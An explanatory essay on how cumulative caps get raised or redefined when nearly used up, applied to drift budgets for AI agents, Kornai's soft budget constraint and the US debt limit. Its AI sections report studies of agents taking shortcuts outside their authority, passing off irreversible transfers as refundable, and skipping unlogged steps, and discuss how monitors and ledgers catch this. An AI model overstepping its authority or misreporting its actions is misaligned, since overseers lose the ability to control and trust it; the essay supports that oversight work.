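# Raising or redefining cumulative limits once they are nearly exhausted

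## What a cumulative cap is and how one is loosened

A cumulative cap is a limit on a running total. Legislatures cap public debt, governments cap the greenhouse gases a country emits over a span of years, and software companies cap the minutes a service may be down in a month. Every new loan, tonne or minute counts against the cap, and the amount left is called the headroom. People often loosen a cap when little headroom is left. They raise the limit, restart the count or stop counting some entries, and the total ends up higher than the original cap allowed.

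The condition itself is short. Write c₁, c₂ and so on for the charges that successive actions incur, and B for the cap. Then at every step t

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ ≤ B

and the headroom is B minus the sum on the left. A limit on single actions has a different form: each charge, taken alone, must stay at or below some figure m. Under that rule a hundred actions can add up to 100m and a thousand to 1,000m, so the total has no ceiling unless someone also limits the number of actions.

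*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents, AI programs that place orders with suppliers. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 an order, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. When a price alert gave all the agents the same reason to buy, every order was within its own limit, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its tolerance. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times the tolerance. When the orders instead drew on one shared account, and any order that would overdraw it was refused, exposure stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs. The simulation was built so that the amount charged to the account for each order was always correct, which may not be true in a real system.

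The same thing happens when no money is being added up. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the breach. In a study with 80 volunteers, those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, while those who saw the pending action linked to the earlier steps behind it approved 29 of 120. The study was too small to show that this display works better than a plain chronological log.

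### An agent, a database and 60 points

One way to organise AI work on large tasks is to divide it by role, an arrangement that Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, calls an "open agency". Some systems propose plans, others evaluate them, and others carry out the selected plan in small steps, within limits on time and budget. Very capable models could fill any or all of these roles. Because the plan has to pass between roles, it exists as a description that people can read and later compare with what happened.

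PostgresAI, a company that sells database tools, has built something close to this. In its *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), one AI model drafts a change to a live database, another reviews it, and a fixed program with no discretion applies it. Models acting alone had caused 13 measured harms. When the company replayed their changes through this system, the system blocked 12 of the harms and approved 377 of 378 other changes. The vendor ran this test itself, after the fact and on the same cases.

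A fixed program cannot drift far, because it applies only approved steps. An AI agent doing the same work has some latitude, and on a long job it needs some to handle problems that no plan foresaw, such as malformed records and missing permissions. But the evaluators judged the plan before the work began, and drift happens during the work. Each departure from the plan may be defensible on its own while together they add up to a job that nobody approved.

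There is some evidence that one departure makes another more likely. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, across 22 models and 108 tasks. It measured how far each run strayed from the set of tools that most successful runs used. Failed runs had strayed no further than successful ones by the halfway point, but they had strayed further by the three-quarter point. A call to a tool outside the set made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to fall outside it too. The usual set of tools is a looser standard than an approved plan, but a monitor that looks at one call at a time would miss a build-up of departures from either.

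Drift can also happen without an attacker. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks with an adequate permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside their authority. The more capable models took a shortcut in 43 to 61% of runs. This was a stress test, so the figures do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

Suppose a company has an AI agent move its customer database to a new system. The job warrants more checks than an edit to documentation, a contrast Bhati (2026) also draws in *Beyond Code Generation*. The approved plan has 2,000 steps and takes six weeks. An auditor gives the agent drift points for departing from the plan: 1 point for a step out of order, 3 for a skipped step, and 5 for an action outside the plan. The categories follow *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), which scores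 coding agents on skipped phases, wrong order and behaviour outside the plan, but the point values are invented. The company will tolerate 3 points per 100 steps, so the cap for 2,000 steps is 60.

Late in the job the agent has used 54 points and has 6 left. An action outside the plan costs 5, so it may go ahead, leaving 1. A step out of order then costs 1, which uses the last point. In that case, *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), whose budget covers estimated risk rather than drift, allows the step and then stops the workflow. Skipping a step instead would have cost 3, more than the 1 point left, so the same rule would have required the agent to look for another action.

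This check comes before the action, which matters because a later check can let the total exceed the cap. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a budget for military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the agent pauses for human re-authorisation once the running total reaches the budget. With a budget of 5.0, an agent at 4.9 could take an action scored 0.8 and pause only at 5.7.

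### Who acts, who counts and who decides

The migration involves three parties. The executor, here the agent, acts and uses up the cap. The cap-setter, here the company's head of engineering, has the authority to change the cap. The budget holder, here the auditor, keeps the account from a log that the agent cannot edit and can refuse the next charge.

An agent that keeps its own account decides how much its departures count toward the limit, and if it skips a step without logging the omission, the step appears to have been carried out. Hossain and colleagues therefore build their ledger from recorded events, never from the agent's description of them. In the purchasing simulation, agents that passed off final transfers as refundable exceeded the company's loss tolerance in 77% of runs, while the account still appeared to be in order.

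An agent that could change the cap would be in an even stronger position. The limit of 60 would then be only a statement of intent, because the agent it is meant to stop could change it.

The problem is less obvious when the head of engineering both sets the cap and keeps the account. The agent still answers to someone else, but the same person can now either refuse more budget or raise the cap, and nobody else has to know that the cap has moved. If that person also has to deliver the migration on time, they always have a reason to raise it. Sahoo gives the operational commander two of these powers, setting a mission's budget and authorising its replenishment, although other bodies check how the agent classifies its actions and whether it can get round the limit.

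### Eight ways to loosen a cap

Every example in the table starts with a cap of 60 and 54 points used. The last column gives the highest total the agent could then reach, measured from the original plan and using the original point values.

| Way of loosening | What the cap-setter does | Example | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | Writes a higher number | The cap goes from 60 to 80 | 80 |
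| Suspend | Switches the cap off for a time | No cap in the final week, when the agent uses 30 points | 84 in this case; no limit in principle |
| Clear the account | Restarts the count at zero | The 54 points vanish and 60 are free again | 114 |
| Exempt entries | Strikes some charges out | 20 points for urgent repairs no longer count | 80 |
| Move the baseline | Measures drift from a newer plan | A revised plan absorbs past departures worth 30 points | 90 |
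| Lengthen the period | Lets the allowance run on | Six weeks become nine, at ten points a week | 90 |
| Change what counts | Alters the scale of charges | Departures now cost half, so 6 points buy 12 old ones | 66 |
| Relax the target | Lowers the standard behind the cap | 4 points per 100 steps instead of 3, over 2,000 steps | 80 |

Raising a cap changes the stated number, and relaxing the target behind it changes that number once someone recalculates it. Clearing the running total, exempting entries, moving the baseline and changing what counts are easier to overlook because they can all leave the "60" in the policy document unchanged.

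Exemptions are awkward because several people can grant them without seeing one another's. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes an underwriting pipeline of five components, each approved separately. Several components each removed one exception, acting within their own remit. Together, these removals changed who had the authority to decide the case, which none of the components had permission to do. In the migration, four managers who each strike out a 5-point charge produce the 20 points in the table.

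*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) shows how much a measured exposure rate depends on what is counted. In its test, users pressed an agent to widen a contact list beyond what the agent was authorised to use. In all fifteen runs, the agent made at least one search that dropped an authorised restriction, and in two it also contacted people outside the permitted group. The exposure rate is therefore 13% if completed contacts are counted and 100% if searches are. A cap-setter who switched between these measures halfway through would drastically change the recorded exposure even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

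*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a simulated agent ran for 300 steps under rules that forbade certain tools. The agent never broke a rule, but the share of its calls that went to the safest tools fell from 72% at the start to 26% by the end. Fernandez could measure this shift only by freezing a record of the agent's behaviour at the moment of authorisation and using it as the baseline for every comparison. If Fernandez had refreshed the record every fifty steps, each comparison would have been with behaviour that had already shifted. The 90 in the table is therefore a minimum. If the revised plan also changes steps still to come, the agent can depart from the original plan on those steps too without it counting toward the cap.

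### The effective cap

The effective cap is the total permitted after counting every raise, reset, exemption and redefinition. A change is therefore a loosening, whatever it is called, if the executor could reach a larger total under the new rules than under the old ones, using the same prices, baseline and starting date for both.

Whether a change loosens or tightens a cap can depend on when it is made. Suppose the head of engineering raises the cap to 80 and, to look strict, doubles the points counted for every action from now on. The agent has used 54 points, so it has 26 left, which allow as much activity as 13 did before. Its total, measured at the old rate, can therefore reach 67, which is a small loosening. The same change on the first day would have tightened the effective cap to 40.

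Repetition matters more than the size of any one step. If the cap-setter clears the account k times, each time when it is full, the effective cap is (k + 1) × B. Two clearings raise an effective cap of 60 to 180, while three raises of 10% each bring it to just under 80.

Some changes pass the test. A cap of 60 points a month permits 180 over a three-month job from the outset, so the monthly renewal doesn't loosen it (though it may still be a poor design, since an executor can pace itself to fit). Lengthening the period doesn't loosen a cap either if the number stays the same, because 60 points over nine weeks is no more than 60 over six. Pooling a limit of 10 points in each of six weeks into one limit of 60 also leaves the final total unchanged, but it lets the agent use all 60 in the first week. The test therefore has to compare the totals allowed by every date on which the old rules set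 a limit, not just the last one.

### When a revision is right

Here, "loosening" describes a change to the cap, whether or not the change is justified. Suppose the plan assumed that moving the old database would take 2,000 steps and, at 3 points per 100 steps, set the cap at 60. If a fresh inventory finds that the move needs 3,000 steps, the cap should have been 90 all along. If the head of engineering instead raises the cap to 90 without an inventory, when the agent is at 54 points and the launch date is near, the effective cap is the same.

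Timing doesn't show whether raising a cap is justified. Raising one that is nearly used up is suspicious, because that is when the executor most wants a higher cap, but it is also when people learn most about whether the number was sensible. Caps are sometimes set too low or too high. In the purchasing simulation, a budget equal to the company's tolerance let routine orders through before the rush and then held up later ones until the next renewal, while a budget of twice the tolerance produced overdrafts in up to a third of runs.

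Heavy use of a cap is ambiguous evidence. Some departures from a plan are improvements. The coding agents in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, for example, sometimes left their plan to run extra tests on a patch. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for detecting drift in AI agents, therefore treats a crossed threshold as necessary but not sufficient for remedial action, and sends an agent up to one and a half times over the threshold to review first. Cao and colleagues found that 86% of the tasks they analysed had at least one run that finished the job within bounds, so an agent that has drifted a long way may have had an impossible plan or may equally have ignored a workable one.

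The kind of reason offered helps more than the date. Someone who has never seen the drift account can check an inventory of steps. The inventory could also have gone against the agent. If it had found 1,500 steps, the same rule would have set the cap at 45, and the agent, which had already used 54 points, would have had to stop at once.

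## Why a cap gives way when it is nearly used up

Even a careful and resolute cap-setter may loosen a cap just as it starts to bind. By then the executor has already done most of the harm the cap allowed, and stopping does not undo it. Stopping may also waste a job that is nearly finished. A cap-setter who weighs only what can still be gained or lost may therefore raise the cap for a plan they would have rejected at the start, had they known how much harm it would do in total. Economists call this problem the soft budget constraint.

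### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea of the soft budget constraint in the 1970s while studying the planned economies of Eastern Europe, where the state regularly covered the losses of failing firms. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) explains that a firm's budget constraint softens when it can spend more than it earns because another institution, typically the state, will pay the difference. The help can come as subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more likely a firm thinks a rescue is, the softer its constraint.

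The definition depends on what the firm believes will happen, so a constraint can be soft before anyone has been rescued. Kornai (2014) argues in *The soft budget constraint* that single bailouts do not create the problem, which develops once people come to expect them. By that standard, raising a cap once after an honest recount of the work need not soften it, but raising it habitually does.

The losses can be large. The Soviet Union's budget deficit rose from zero to 30% of national output in its last years, largely because the state could not stop supporting defence, energy and agriculture, according to *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* (Guriev, 2017).

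One possible explanation is ideology, since socialist governments had promised full employment and closing firms would have broken that promise. In *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, Maskin (1996) looks instead for a cause in how an economy is organised. He defines a budget constraint as soft if a firm can later extract a larger subsidy or loan than the funder would have thought efficient at the outset. This definition does not depend on socialism, and in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003) apply the concept to market economies too.

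### A loan to a slow project

The standard model comes from Dewatripont and Maskin's *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). Maskin's 1996 article gives a shorter version.

A bank lends to entrepreneurs who have no capital. Every project needs 1 unit of capital per period. Fast projects finish in one period and slow ones take two. Entrepreneurs know which kind they have, but the bank finds out only after making the first loan. The bank sets the terms and takes all the money a project visibly earns. The entrepreneur gets only private benefits, such as a better reputation or money diverted from the project. These benefits outweigh the entrepreneur's costs if the project is completed, but not if the bank abandons it.

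Some invented numbers show how this works. A fast project returns 1.3, a profit of 0.3. A slow project uses 2 units of capital and then returns either 3.2 or nothing. The bank can improve the odds by supervising the project, but a success probability of q costs it 2q². Its best choice is q = 0.8, which costs 1.28. Over both periods the bank can then expect

0.8 × 3.2 − 1.28 − 2 = −0.72

No bank would knowingly start such a project. But by the time the bank learns that the project is slow, it has already spent the first unit. It loses 1 if it stops and expects to lose only 0.72 if it lends again, so it lends again. Maskin's general condition is that the bank refinances a slow project whenever the net return over both periods is above −1. A project with a net return between −1 and 0 is therefore not worth starting, but the bank will finish it once the first unit is spent.

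The bank ignores the first unit, which is gone either way, as textbooks recommend. The second unit costs 1 and brings in 1.28 after supervision costs, so it is a good investment on its own. The bank is therefore not committing the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing because one has already paid so much.

Entrepreneurs with slow projects also foresee the rescue, and they apply for loans because the completed project will leave them better off. Suppose ten entrepreneurs apply, eight with fast projects and two with slow ones. The bank earns 2.4 on the fast projects and loses 1.44 on the slow ones, leaving 0.96. If it could convince everyone that it would abandon slow projects, those two entrepreneurs would stay away and it would keep the whole 2.4. It can't, because everyone knows that abandoning a slow project would leave the bank worse off than rescuing it.

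Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the problem gets worse if the central lender maximises the benefit to society instead of its own profit, because it then also counts the entrepreneur's gain from finishing as a reason to pay.

### Splitting the money between two lenders

Now suppose there are two banks with 1 unit each. The first bank makes the initial loan and supervises the project, but it has no money left for a second loan. The entrepreneur must get that loan from the second bank, which cannot see how well the first bank supervised.

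The second bank needs to recover its 1 unit on average. If it believes the project has an 80% chance of success, it will ask for 1.25 of the 3.2 that a success brings. That leaves the first bank with 1.95, so careful supervision now earns it less, and its best choice of q falls from 0.8 to about 0.49. The second bank can foresee this and will ask for about 2.05 instead, which reduces the first bank's best choice to about 0.29. To break even at those odds, the second bank would need almost 3.5, more than the project can return. No terms work for both banks, so the rescue doesn't happen. Entrepreneurs with slow projects see this in advance and do not apply.

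The split works here because it makes the rescue less valuable, not because either bank is stricter than the single bank was. Adding a second approver to a drift cap would therefore not harden it if that approver has the same information and weighs the same costs and benefits as the first, since both will reach the same answer.

Hardening the constraint can also block good projects, because small banks may refuse to see through slow projects that are very profitable. Dewatripont and Maskin show that an economy can settle into a state where banks are small and even capable entrepreneurs choose quick, moderately profitable projects. In another stable outcome of their model, large banks finance long projects, including some bad ones, and everyone is at least as well off as in the first. A drift cap that nobody can ever raise would likewise stop some jobs that ought to continue.

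It also matters who decides on refinancing. Maskin describes a variant by the economist David Li in which refinancing is refused only if both the bank and the entrepreneur agree to stop. Suppose the bank would lose 1 by stopping and a total of 1.1 by finishing, so it would rather stop. If the entrepreneur gains 0.3 from completion, the bank would have to pay them 0.3 to agree. That is more than the 0.1 it would save, so it funds the project. A company that lets the team running an AI agent veto a shutdown could likewise end up paying for work that the cap-setter alone would have stopped.

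A bank that lends year after year could build a reputation for toughness by abandoning a few slow projects at a loss, and that might deter later ones. Maskin acknowledges that in the models he reviews, the failure of reputation and of other ways to commit is "simply assumed, rather than explained". The models show what follows if a funder cannot bind itself, but they do not prove that every funder is in that position.

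### The migration at 60 points

The database migration from the previous section has the same structure. Suppose the completed migration is worth 100 to the company and each drift point causes an expected 1.2 of harm, in the same units. The cap is 60 points. At that level of drift the plan is worth 100 − 72 = 28, so the company approves it. The plan then turns out to need 90 points.

Had the company known this beforehand, it would have valued the plan at

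100 − 1.2 × 90 = 100 − 108 = −8

and rejected it. But the head of engineering learns it only when the agent has used all 60 points. The 72 of harm from those points is already done. Finishing takes 30 more points, so from here the choice to finish is worth

100 − 1.2 × 30 = 100 − 36 = +64

If the half-moved database is worth nothing, stopping gains the company nothing, and the head of engineering raises the cap. Over the whole job, the company loses 8 if it finishes and 72 if it stops. The 72 corresponds to the bank's lost first unit.

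Now suppose that the agent can stop safely. The old system still runs, the tables that the agent has moved work on their own, and together they are worth 70. Finishing is worth only 64, so the head of engineering refuses the raise. The decision changes because stopping is worth more, while the cap, the harm from drift and people's discipline stay the same.

How firmly a cap on drift holds therefore depends on how much the best available way to stop preserves. If stopping preserved 72, exactly the harm already done, the company would face the same choice at 60 points as at the start, and would finish only the plans that were worth starting. If stopping preserved nothing, it would finish any 90-point plan worth more than 36, although only those worth more than 108 were worth starting. If stopping preserved 70, the only bad plans it would finish would be those worth between 106 and 108.

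The calculation assumes that the eightieth point of drift does no more harm than the eighth. If departures compound, the later points may do much more. If the harm exceeds 3.33 per point over the last 30 points, it would outweigh the value of the finished migration, and the head of engineering should refuse the raise even if stopping preserves nothing.

### Planning the stopping points

For the migration, a stopping point might come after each group of tables, once the agent has moved them, checked them and confirmed that the old system can still take over. The planners have to build in these stops before work starts. At 60 points, with customer records split between two systems, it may be too late to add one.

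Getting back to a stopping point can also use up the cap. Suppose that backing out of a half-moved table takes two actions outside the plan, at 5 points each. The agent then needs to turn back while 10 points remain, at a running total of 50. If it carries on to 60, it can't back out safely without a raise, and a cap-setter who has to raise the cap anyway may well raise it enough for the agent to finish.

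Leaving the stopping points to the executor would be unwise. Maskin reviews a model by the economist Ilya Segal in which a monopoly can make a free investment that would turn its losses into profits. While it runs at a loss, the government will subsidise it to keep its product available, so the monopoly may decline the investment if the subsidy exceeds the profit it would make. The team behind an AI agent could be in a similar position, since a job is more likely to have its cap raised if more would be lost by abandoning it. An agent trained to finish jobs might also learn to skip stopping points, even if nobody intended that. The approved plan should therefore specify the stopping points, and the budget holder should check that each one works before the agent moves on.

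### How repeated raises add up

A cap-setter who grants one raise may soon face another request. Suppose that each time the cap runs out, the cap-setter raises it by D points with probability p, and that the executor uses every raise in full. The chance of at least one raise is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. The expected number of raises is therefore

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

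and the expected final total is

B + Dp / (1 − p)

If a cap starts at 60 and the cap-setter has a 0.8 probability of raising it by 15 each time it is nearly used up, there are four raises on average and the expected total is 120. But the total varies widely. One time in five there is no raise and it stays at 60, while about one time in nine there are at least ten raises and it reaches 210 or more.

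The probability p corresponds to Kornai's measure of softness, the expected chance of a rescue. When p is high, a small change in it has a large effect on the expected total. Increasing p from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the expected total from 120 to 195, while keeping p at 0.8 and doubling the size of each raise to 30 points lifts it only to 180. As p approaches 1, the expected total grows without limit. The US debt limit, which Congress has raised many times, comes close to that case.

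The formula overstates the total for a job that finishes early, because the executor then stops asking. It may also understate the total, because it treats p as fixed and p may rise as the job goes on. If the head of engineering raises the migration's cap from 60 to 75, the agent will need only 15 more points when it next runs out. Finishing will then be worth 100 − 18 = 82, which makes the second request harder to refuse than the first.

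A poor estimate of the remaining work is even more dangerous. Suppose that every time the agent runs out, an honest new forecast is that it needs 30 more points. The comparison is 64 against 0 each time, so the head of engineering grants the raise. After three raises the agent has used 150 points and caused 180 of harm on a job worth 100. Each decision was correct if the forecast was correct, so the remedy is to discount the forecast once it has been wrong three times.

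### Why a good decision each time can make a bad policy

A policy of rescues can be a mistake even if each rescue is the best choice when it is made. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why. A government that chooses the best policy in each period, given the situation at the time, can get a worse result than one that follows a fixed rule, because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. This can happen even if everyone agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what its actions will do. A plan that is best when made, but that its maker will later want to abandon, is now called time-inconsistent.

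"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of building on a flood plain. Society would be better off with no houses there, but once people have built them, the best response is to protect them with dams and levees, even though these are expensive. People know this, so they build, and the government then pays for the protection. If they had believed that the government would refuse, they would have built elsewhere, and there would have been no houses to protect.

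Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it is the efficient choice, but if a government were known to do this, people would invent less. Kydland and Prescott make a similar argument about inflation, and economists later used it to support independent central banks.

In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, the later decision-maker leaves out the product of two effects: how much people's earlier choices respond to the policy they expect later, and how much those earlier choices matter to society. If either effect is zero, choosing the best policy at each stage does no harm. Kydland and Prescott stress that the error is "not due to myopia". The later decision-maker can take the whole future into account and still go wrong, because the choices that the policy influenced have already been made.

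In the migration, the planners write the plan before the head of engineering is asked to raise the cap at 60 points, so the head of engineering takes the plan as given. But if planners have seen caps of 60 become 90, they can submit a plan that needs 90 points and say that it needs 60. The plan then appears to be worth 28 instead of −8, and the company approves it. The harm from habitually raising caps therefore occurs mainly in later plans, and no single comparison of 64 with 0 includes it.

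How much raising a cap harms later plans depends on whether planners respond to past raises. Human teams probably do. An AI planner with no access to the history might not, in which case sensible raises would do little harm. But developers may train planners on records of which plans were approved and completed, and a planner could learn from those records, without understanding why, that low estimates succeed.

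### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists offer a different explanation, in which the decision-maker does make a mistake. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, argued that people put more into a failing course of action when they are personally responsible for choosing it. This is known as escalation of commitment. Participants in the experiment made two investment decisions in turn. The experiment varied whether they were responsible for the first decision and whether it turned out well or badly. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) adapts this design to test language models.

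The head of engineering who approved the migration would be a natural candidate. They might raise the cap to avoid admitting that they chose a bad plan, even when stopping is worth 70 and finishing is worth only 64.

The evidence for Staw's result is mixed. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 365 participants and found no escalation. People invested more in the projects that looked more promising. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) ran a version under the standard methods of experimental economics. Its participants did react differently to bad news when it involved a financial loss and they had made the original investment themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support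 for Staw in a preregistered study, whose researchers fixed their plans in advance. Personal responsibility may well matter in some settings, but these results are too uneven to treat it as the main reason that caps give way.

Some behaviour that looks like escalation is rational for the person doing it. Guriev models an official who supervises a state-owned firm and earns a bonus if it succeeds. When the firm fails, closing or selling it would serve the public best. But that would expose the official's poor supervision and end any hope of the bonus, so the official gambles more public money on a recovery. A head of engineering whose promotion depends on the migration has a similar reason to raise the cap, even without any false beliefs.

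The soft budget constraint and time inconsistency don't require an irrational cap-setter either. Both can arise when a cap-setter acting in the organisation's interests calculates correctly after the early costs have become irreversible. Of these explanations, only escalation of commitment depends on an error of judgement. A company could look for that error in its records by checking whether cap-setters raised the cap even when stopping safely was clearly worth more than finishing.

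The causes call for different remedies. If the cause is pride or a bonus, it helps to give the decision to someone who did not approve the plan and gains nothing from its completion. Most earlier evidence came from students in controlled settings, so Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this kind of separation in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. But a newcomer with no stake in the migration would still compare 64 with 0 and grant the raise, unless the company made stopping worth more than 64.

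## Raising the number and clearing the account: US federal budget limits

The US Congress has put two cumulative caps on its own budget decisions. The debt limit caps what the federal government may owe, and Congress raises or suspends it whenever it starts to constrain borrowing. The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 caps what new laws may add to the deficit, and Congress has always avoided or cancelled the penalty for exceeding that cap. Congress passes both the laws that use up each cap and the laws that loosen it.

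### What the debt limit restricts

The debt limit covers more than 99% of federal debt, according to *The Debt Limit* (2025), a briefing from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. This includes debt owed to investors and to the government's own accounts, such as the Social Security trust funds, which hold Treasury securities. Federal debt is roughly the running total of past deficits minus past surpluses, so a surplus restores some room under the limit.

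Congress used to approve each issue of federal debt in a separate law. During the First World War, it set a ceiling so that the Treasury could borrow more freely beneath it. Congress set the first limit on nearly all federal debt in 1939, according to *Debt Ceiling Q&A* (2026) from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits. That limit was $45 billion, about 10% more than the government then owed.

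Congress sets taxes and spending in laws separate from the debt limit, and if those laws leave a deficit, the Treasury has to borrow the difference.

### Getting past the limit

When federal debt reaches the limit, the Treasury can keep borrowing for a while by using what it calls extraordinary measures. For example, it normally invests some retirement contributions from federal employees in special Treasury securities, which count toward the limit. If it stops doing so, the counted debt is lower and it can borrow that much more from the public. The government still owes the employees this money, but the obligation temporarily doesn't count toward the limit. The Treasury restores the funds once it can borrow normally again.

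These periods have lasted between 5 and 231 days over roughly the past decade, according to CRS's *Debt Limit Suspensions* (2025). The latest lasted 164 days in 2025. The limit stayed at $36.1 trillion until the end of that period, but CRS estimates that debt changed by $369 billion over the period.

Congress can also suspend the limit, as it has done eight times since 2013. The Treasury then borrows what it needs, and when the suspension ends, the limit resets to the level of the debt at that point, without Congress voting on an amount. The limit was $21,988 billion before the suspension of August 2019 and $28,401 billion when it was reinstated two years later, after a pandemic that Congress had not foreseen when it voted for the suspension.

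A suspension also leaves almost no room under the limit when it ends. If the head of engineering suspended the migration's cap at 54 points, let the agent run to 84 and then announced a new cap of 84, the agent would need another raise immediately. The Treasury is in much the same position, and until 2025 it turned to extraordinary measures on the first business day after each suspension lapsed.

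In July 2025 Congress raised the debt limit by $5 trillion to $41.1 trillion as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law. CRFB expects the law to add $4.1 trillion to the debt, including interest, which would use up much of the new headroom.

By 27 November 2026 the debt subject to the limit had reached $40.62 trillion, about $480 billion below the limit (Pringle, 2026, *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown*). At the recent pace of $8 billion a day, it would reach the limit in late January 2027, but debt rises unevenly because tax receipts and refunds come in bursts. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, expects the government to reach the limit in February or March (Rainey, 2026, *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027*). It estimates that extraordinary measures will then last six to nine months, which puts the "X-date", when the Treasury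 can no longer pay all its bills, around October 2027. Bank of America's analysts have also moved their forecast for reaching the limit from May to as early as February (Ma, 2026, *The U.S. will hit its debt limit sooner than expected*).

### Ninety-one changes or more than a hundred

The Peterson Foundation, which campaigns to reduce the federal debt, counts 91 raises since the start of 1959. CRS counts 104 modifications since the end of the Second World War. The Foundation's later starting date may account for the whole difference, but the totals also depend on what counts as a change.

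CRS's *Votes on Measures to Adjust the Statutory Debt Limit, 1978 to Present* (2023) lists 62 laws up to June 2023. Seven of them, including four from October 1990, changed only the date on which the limit expired. The Budget Control Act of 2011 appears once, although it let the limit rise in three steps. Counting laws, higher limits or steps would therefore give three different totals.

None of these totals is good evidence of indiscipline, because the limit is set in dollars while prices and the economy grow. Debt subject to the limit fell from 118% of national output in 1946 to 32% in 1981, even though Congress kept raising the limit. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the debt was back up to 125%. A fixed cap of 60 drift points would also need regular raises if migrations kept getting longer.

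The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counts 13 periods between 2011 and 2025 when federal debt had reached the limit and Congress had not yet acted. Congress ended all 13 by raising or suspending the limit.

### What the impasses cost

GAO's *Debt Limit* (March 2026) estimates what these delays cost taxpayers. Two Treasury bills that mature a few days apart normally have almost the same yield, because the same government will repay both. But if one matures just before the X-date and the other just after it, investors demand a higher yield on the later bill. GAO used this gap to measure investors' worry, then estimated how much that worry had raised yields at Treasury auctions.

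The extra interest came to between $107 million and $161 million in 2024 dollars across eight impasses from 2011 to 2023. The higher figure is about what the Treasury now borrows in half an hour. GAO found no measurable cost for the two impasses of 2021, when demand for safe assets was unusually strong.

The estimate is deliberately limited to the first year of interest on securities that the Treasury sold during the weeks of acute concern, and GAO acknowledges that its method may understate the effect. GAO had earlier estimated that the 2011 impasse alone cost $1.3 billion.

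The disruption to markets was larger. Many investors avoided securities due for payment in the month after the X-date, which were worth between $1.3 trillion and $5.9 trillion, depending on the impasse. In 2013 the yield on the most exposed bill rose to more than five times the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. Investors have since drawn up plans for a default and refused some securities as collateral.

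Kornai judges how soft a limit is by the expected chance of a rescue. By that standard, the debt limit is very soft but not completely so. If investors were certain that Congress would always act in time, the two bills would have the same yield.

### Why Congress always raises it

The debt limit restricts borrowing after Congress has already approved spending, such as pensions and military pay, and cut taxes. Refusing to raise the limit doesn't reverse those decisions. The Treasury must still pay its bills by law, but it can't legally borrow the money to do so.

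The government makes more than 80 million payments a month and its revenue doesn't cover them all, so it would default if Congress refused to raise the limit. CRFB cites an estimate by Moody's Analytics that a default could shrink the economy by 4%, destroy nearly 6 million jobs and cut household wealth by $12 trillion. Stopping the migration in the previous section's sunk-cost model gained the company nothing, but refusing to raise the debt limit would do enormous new damage. Even a Congress that regretted all its past borrowing would therefore raise it.

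An account of drift could have the same flaw if the auditor charged departures too late. Suppose that in week two the agent takes a shortcut that will force it to make three repairs outside the plan in week five, at 5 points each. If the auditor charges the 15 points in week five, refusing the repairs would leave the company with a damaged database, so the head of engineering will find a way to provide the points. If the auditor charges them in week two, refusing them only means giving up the shortcut.

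GAO recommends a similar change for the debt limit, with Congress deciding on borrowing when it decides on taxes and spending. Congress could set the limit in its annual budget resolution, let the administration raise it unless Congress objects, or authorise whatever borrowing its laws require. As of January 2026, Congress had not acted on the recommendation. Abolishing the limit has some support in both parties. *How Democrats Could Work With Trump to Eliminate the Debt Ceiling* (Popli, 2026) reported that President Trump wants to scrap it and that Brendan Boyle, a Democratic congressman, hopes to work with him on this in 2027.

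### What the deadline has extracted

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, defends the limit in *How Congress Should Respond to the Debt Limit*. It argues that having to ask for more borrowing makes lawmakers re-examine the policies behind the debt, and warns that abolishing the limit would signal to investors that nothing constrains US fiscal policy.

Most of the big deficit-reduction agreements since 1980 came with an increase in the debt limit, according to CRFB. The 1990 agreement, for example, raised the limit by $915 billion and contained nearly $500 billion of savings over five years. CRFB adds that the deadline sometimes prompted the savings, while at other times Congress attached the increase to a deal it was already making.

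The Budget Control Act of 2011 is a good test because the bargain was explicit and a decade of results followed. The Act let the debt limit rise by $2.1 trillion. In return, it capped discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress votes on each year, and made other changes, saving a total of $917 billion over ten years. It also set up a joint committee to find at least $1.2 trillion more, with automatic cuts from 2013 as the penalty if the committee failed. The committee failed and Congress allowed the cuts to take effect, so the deadline had produced real savings.

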